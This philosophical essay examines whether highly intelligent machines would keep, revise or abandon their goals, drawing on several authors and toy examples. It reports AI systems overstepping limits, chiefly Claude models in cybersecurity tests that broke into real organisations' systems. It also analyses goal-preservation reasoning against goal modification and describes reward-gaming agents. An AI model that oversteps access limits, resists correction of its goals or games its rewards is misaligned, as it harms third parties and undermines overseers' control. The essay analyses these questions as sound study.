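In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker considers stories in which a machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, or one told to make people happy puts them on dopamine drips. He calls these stories self-refuting because the machine would have to be brilliant enough to rewire brains but "so imbecilic that it would wreak havoc based on elementary blunders of misunderstanding". For Pinker, intelligence includes working out what a speaker intends and choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals.

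This answers the charge of misunderstanding well. A machine that knew enough to rewire brains would surely know that people who ask for happiness aren't asking to be put on a drip. But Pinker also writes that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence", because being smart isn't the same as wanting something. He uses this distinction to argue that a clever machine needn't want to dominate anybody. It also implies that a machine could work out what a speaker intended and not want to do it.

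Skill at balancing conflicting goals doesn't help if the machine has only one goal. Suppose the dam controller scores plans only on the water level. One plan keeps the level exactly right but floods the town, and scores 10. Another lets the level vary slightly but spares the town, and scores 9. The controller can forecast the flood house by house and still choose the first plan. If its designers subtract a point for every flooded house, it will choose the second plan with the same forecast.

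Pinker also points out that engineers test machines before giving them control, and that rates of fatal accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks. That may be a reason to expect people to notice a bad scoring in time, but it doesn't show that the machine would notice.

In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019) responded to Stuart Russell's example of a climate control system that reduces carbon dioxide by getting rid of people. She argued that general intelligence requires common sense, values and social judgement, and that these would temper a machine's pursuit of its objectives. In a later debate, quoted in *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, she said it was a fallacy to think that a machine could be smarter than people in all respects and not understand why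 they had asked it to fix the climate. This responds to the charge that the machine wouldn't understand the purpose of its goal. Her earlier claim about values goes further, because it implies that the machine would also care about that purpose.

Mitchell's column for Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022), describes a machine that didn't understand the purpose of its goal. A programmer wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop hitting the furniture, so he rewarded it for speed and punished it whenever its front bumper struck something. The robot learned to drive backwards. It had responded correctly to its rewards, but it had no access to the reason for the punishment, which any person in the room could have guessed.

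She expects more of a general intelligence because human intelligence is closely tied to our emotions, desires and sense of self. She thinks a machine's goals, like ours, would probably have to develop through a social and cultural upbringing. She acknowledged in 2019 that she couldn't prove that intelligence is inseparable from these things.

Human beings are weak evidence for the claim about values, because evolution and upbringing gave them both their intelligence and their goals. Pinker concludes from the same facts that intelligence and goals occur together in humans only because natural selection produced both. Social judgement doesn't guarantee concern for others either, since a successful con artist has to understand the victim's hopes and fears very well.

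*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a different reason to doubt that a brilliant machine could care about only one thing. Far too many steps might lead towards a distant goal for any agent to examine them all. An agent with many values can use them to filter out all but the kinds of step that have worked before. An agent that cared only about paperclips would have no such filter, so it would remain stuck in a very small niche.

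A planner needs some way to filter its options. Chess programs filter moves by estimating how promising each position is, and they don't need to value a strong position for its own sake. A paperclip maker could learn to look out for electricity, money and allies in the same way. The argument therefore supports the claim that an agent needs a rich set of instrumental goals, but leaves open whether it also needs many final ones.

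### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turn this disagreement about reflection into a dilemma. They reconstruct a familiar argument as follows:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would then be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity's existence.

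Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". The first premise is that a machine would escape control because it had *general* intelligence, the whole range of human abilities taken further. The second, that intelligence can go with any goal, is true if it means only *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a goal that somebody has supplied. The conclusion doesn't follow if the word changes its meaning between the premises, so they test the argument with each meaning used throughout.

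If both premises are about general intelligence, the claim about goals looks doubtful. People can reflect on their goals, so a machine that greatly exceeded people in every ability should be able to as well. A defender of the claim could say that the machine would be unable to reflect on its goals, would be able to but wouldn't, would reflect on them but never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the result. Müller and Cannon object that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

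If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the claim about escaping control looks doubtful. Programs that play Go far better than any person threaten nobody, because they consider nothing beyond the board. A dangerous machine would have to consider more than the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may abandon a battle to win the war. An adult playing chess with a small child may likewise see that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can widen its view that far would stop before considering whether winning matters.

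They list thoughts that a vastly improved Go program could supposedly have and others that it supposedly couldn't, and find the line between them arbitrary. The line looks less arbitrary if we separate forecasts from rankings. The table does this for four of their examples, assuming a perfect planner that scores outcomes only by games won.

| Thought | Kind of thought | Would the planner accept it? |
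|---|---|---|
| It can't win if somebody turns it off | Forecast | Yes |
| World domination may cause suffering | Forecast | Yes, though its scoring gives the suffering no weight |
| Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones | Ranking | Yes, if inconsistent goals would cost it games |
| Some things are more important than winning | Ranking | Not by its own scoring |

Müller and Cannon list all but the first of these as thoughts the program couldn't have. But the idea of instrumental intelligence doesn't rule out a planner that foresees suffering or avoids inconsistency. The planner could know everything that makes its goal seem absurd to us, though it lacks a ranking by which the goal would be absurd.

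A defender could also say that no goal is really better than any other, so there is nothing for the machine to find out. Müller and Cannon reply that anyone who relies on this claim should say so and argue for it. The corridor robot example doesn't depend on the claim, however. Even if medicine really does matter more than dust, the robot will still go to the dust, because it gives that option the higher score.

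### Judging a goal by the goal one has

Häggström's reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), goes through the four options in turn. A superintelligence could reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do whatever people can. It would also act on any goals it had revised, because AI researchers use "goals" to mean whatever a system acts to achieve. How often it would reflect on its final goals is an open question and may depend on its design. People reflect on their lives more than other animals do, which might suggest that more intelligence brings more reflection, but Häggström admits that this is a wild extrapolation.

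He argues that the machine would rarely revise its final goals. Comparing two goals requires a criterion, and an agent that hasn't yet changed its goal will use the one it has. So a machine that makes paperclips will decide whether to preserve ecosystems instead by comparing how many paperclips each choice leads to.

We can follow this reasoning in the corridor. The right box scores 5 and the left box scores 1, and somebody suggests to the robot that it swap them.

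| Choice | Box the robot then opens | Value by its present scores | Value by the suggested scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present scores | Right | 5 | 1 |
| Swap them | Left | 1 | 5 |

The robot uses its current scores to decide whether to change them, and judged by any set of scores, the best choice is to keep that set. Thinking longer about the change will not lead the robot to a different answer.

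Häggström allows for exceptions. A stronger machine might threaten to smash the paperclip maker and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, it might promise to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The paperclip maker would then change its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

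He also distinguishes considering a thought from accepting it. Anyone can consider the thought that the moon is made of green cheese, but a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept it, because it is false. The Go program can likewise consider the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If "utility" means games won, that thought is also false, since the killing would neither win nor lose any games. On this view, the program does not accept the thought because it is intelligent enough to recognise that it is false.

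The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't rise above its narrow concern with paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal came along, rather than simply making paperclips. He later conceded that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a fixed final goal, which his critics doubt.

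The assumption is safe for AIXI or the corridor robot, since their designers write the goal into them. It is less safe for people, who have many ends and often can't tell which of them are final. Häggström attributes this human flexibility to confusion about what we want. But an agent without one fixed goal has no single standard for judging a new one, so his argument doesn't show that it would resist changing its goals.

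### Whether dropping a goal would be a mistake

A planner with a definite goal may still fail to protect it, depending on how the planner evaluates the future. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied agents that can rewrite themselves. They imagine an intelligent program that earns rewards for playing chess and finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that is always perfectly satisfied. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees what the change would do and judges the future by its current utility function.

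Suppose the corridor robot can rewrite its scores as it makes its first move, so that staying in cell 1 scores 10. Three designs lead to three different results.

| How the robot evaluates the future | What it expects to do after rewriting | Value of rewriting | Value of not rewriting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees the effect and uses its current scores | Stay in cell 1 | 0 | 5 | Keeps its scores |
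| Foresees the effect and uses the scores it will have then | Stay in cell 1 | 10 | 5 | Rewrites them |
| Doesn't foresee the effect | Open the right box as before | 5 | 5 | May do either |

Better prediction would correct the robot that doesn't foresee the effect, but it wouldn't change the one that uses its future scores, because that robot already predicts everything correctly. So an agent with perfect prediction and means-ends reasoning may protect its goal or abandon it, depending on which scores its design uses to evaluate the future.

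Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent doesn't break any rule of means-ends reasoning by dropping its goal. Means-ends reasoning requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and a dropped goal is no longer one of them. Their argument challenges Bostrom's expectation that intelligent agents would preserve their goals because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent keeps pursuing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists dropping the end as one of three ways to resolve a conflict between ends and means.

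In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever somebody offers it. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a piece of cake. She has failed by the standard of a goal she used to have, but she has never failed to achieve a goal while she had it.

A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replied with a simplified version of another of the paper's cases. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She knows this and doesn't press it. According to the critic, she makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and neglects something necessary for getting one. Southan and colleagues, who had anticipated this kind of objection, answer that Marian can't fail to achieve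 her goal by abandoning it until she has abandoned it, and by then it is no longer her goal. The critic responds that the rule concerns taking the necessary means, which she had already failed to do.

Which side is right seems to depend on what Marian wants. If she wants the wall to be blue on Wednesday, losing the goal will leave her with half a blue wall, and the critic is right that she has neglected a necessary means. If she wants only to paint for as long as she cares about painting, she can lose the goal and still get what she wants. A robot that uses its current scores differs from one that uses its future scores in much the same way.

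Southan accepted in the discussion that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and said that the argument doesn't predict what any agent will do. The argument is therefore compatible with Häggström's forecast that a machine whose goal is to make paperclips will protect that goal. If Southan and colleagues are right, the machine could abandon an absurd goal without any error in its means-ends reasoning, but that reasoning gives it no motive to do so.

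### Knowing what is right

Häggström also concedes that most of his reasoning fails if three things are true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and anyone who learns them is moved to act on them. A superintelligent paperclip maker would then discover that its goal was wrong and give it up. Häggström doubts that all three are true, but thinks the possibility that they are lowers the risk without removing it.

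He adds that humanity might not be safe even then. If only pleasure had value, a perfectly moral machine might replace us with something that produced more pleasure from the same matter. There may also be possibilities in between. Stuart Armstrong suggested to him that reflection might lead agents towards one of several stable goals, so their starting point would still affect where they ended up, but most goals would not survive.

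In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung denies that the three claims would guarantee good behaviour. He considers people who understand morality very well in theory but don't care about it. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers and give sound advice, yet have no inclination to follow it. Philosophers who think moral judgements always motivate don't usually deny that such a professor could exist. They say the professor is only using the words, and isn't sincerely judging that anything is wrong. A machine could therefore say that killing is wrong and go on killing, and their theory would imply only that its statement wasn't a genuine moral judgement.

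One could object that such a machine isn't superintelligent because it lacks an ability that people have. That might be a good reason not to use the word, but it wouldn't make the machine any less capable of planning.

Dung also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to moral features of a situation and learning to respond to other features may depend on each other. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, a machine that developed great intelligence would probably develop moral abilities too. Dung replies that understanding what is right doesn't entail wanting to do it. This doesn't fully answer the evidence, because the most obvious thing psychopaths lack is concern for others. If they also learn less well, concern may help with learning.

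Dung draws evidence for the other side from reinforcement learning, in which developers can train a system to be very good at earning almost any reward. Some programs that play video games have found ways to collect points for ever by moving in circles, which they do with great skill even though the goal isn't sensible. Dung leaves open whether developers could use such a wide variety of rewards to train a system that solved a broad range of real problems.

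### Goals that an agent must learn

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that a machine could start out with a goal as definite as that of Häggström's paperclip maker. Programmers would have to specify whether staples count as paperclips, and whether a clip counts if it is only 20 nanometres long, if it is so flimsy that it would snap, or if it has no paper to hold and nobody to use it because the machine has turned them all into more clips. They couldn't settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal was.

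Petersen calls the difficulty here *Hume's dilemma*. Learning requires a standard of correctness. If the machine corrects its final goal by some standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and it has learned nothing. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard. The machine would adjust its goals and beliefs until they supported one another, without treating any of them as fixed. People seem to do something like this when they work out what a good holiday would be for them.

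Petersen then extends the argument to ethics. A machine that can copy and rewrite itself has no sharp boundary between itself and its successors, so it would treat their pursuit of its goals as its own pursuit. It would also see its designers as its predecessors, ask why they wanted paperclips, and conclude that it should make useful ones. Because the designers' goals are connected with other people's, the machine would end up looking for a goal that fitted with everybody's. Petersen thinks this plausibly *is* ethical reasoning.

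The first part of this argument is a good answer to the charge that a machine wouldn't grasp what its goal was for, because a machine with a vague goal has to investigate the goal's purpose before it can do much. The later steps are weaker, because one can recognise where a goal came from without adopting the purpose behind it. People know that a taste for sugar helped their ancestors get enough energy, but still drink diet cola. Coherence by itself also doesn't require concern for others. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who aims to maximise suffering.

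A system can also acquire a final goal through training without reasoning about which goal it ought to have. Each robot that trained with the red box always on the right acquired its goal this way.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be highly ethical at about 30 per cent, because his argument needs several plausible claims to all be true. Six independent claims that were each 82 per cent likely, for example, would all be true only about 30 per cent of the time. He also exempts any goal simple enough for someone to specify completely, such as making as many objects as possible of one exact alloy, shape and size, and the corridor robot's goal is simpler than that.

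### Break-ins during security tests

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes unusually clear cases of capable AI systems that carried on when they should have stopped. In tests of hacking skill, the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

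According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Anthropic said in July that Claude had mistaken the real targets for simulated ones. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this account, the people who set up the tests were largely to blame.

In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case and revised the earlier explanation of the models' behaviour. The assessment concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged this behaviour misaligned, though it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

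Discounting evidence could be a fault in prediction, a lack of concern about harm, or some of each. A calculation shows how these causes might be told apart. Suppose a model gets 10 points for finishing its task, and a model that takes harm into account also loses 1,000 for breaking into a real company. If the second model estimates a 10 per cent chance that the target is real, carrying on is worth 10 − 100 = −90 points. It should stop whenever its estimate is above 1 per cent. A model that ignores harm will carry on even if its estimate is 100 per cent.

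So a model that cared would have had a strong reason to check, even if it was fairly confident that it was in a simulation. The recklessness Anthropic describes therefore suggests that the models gave too little weight to the possible harm, but they may also have let the task distort their beliefs. Testers could learn more by using a properly sealed environment and varying the strength of the evidence that the harm was real. Whether a model stopped once that evidence became unmistakable would show whether it had any concern about the harm.

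We also can't easily tell from these cases whether the models have a consistent tendency or make occasional, unrelated mistakes. Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The fourth turned up among transcripts the scan had missed. These incidents are rare among all the transcripts, but we can't infer from that how often a model went ahead when it faced a real target and had signs that the target was real. To find that out, testers would need to repeat the same situation many times. If the corridor robot opened the box of dust in all 100 runs, we would suspect its scoring or a fixed false belief, whereas we would suspect an unreliable search if it opened each box about half the time.

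Systems like Claude are imperfect tests of how an agent with only prediction and means-ends reasoning would behave. They learned from human writing, which is full of people's goals, moral arguments and second thoughts, and their developers then trained them further in how to behave. If such a model calls a goal absurd and refuses to pursue it, the refusal may come from values it absorbed in training. Prediction alone would let it explain why people find the goal absurd, but wouldn't make it refuse. Recklessness may also come from training. Accounts of hacking exercises usually describe targets set up for contestants to attack, and a model that imitated a keen contestant would attack them. A minimal agent would have neither the scruples nor the enthusiasm, and whether the target was real would affect its choice only if that changed the score.
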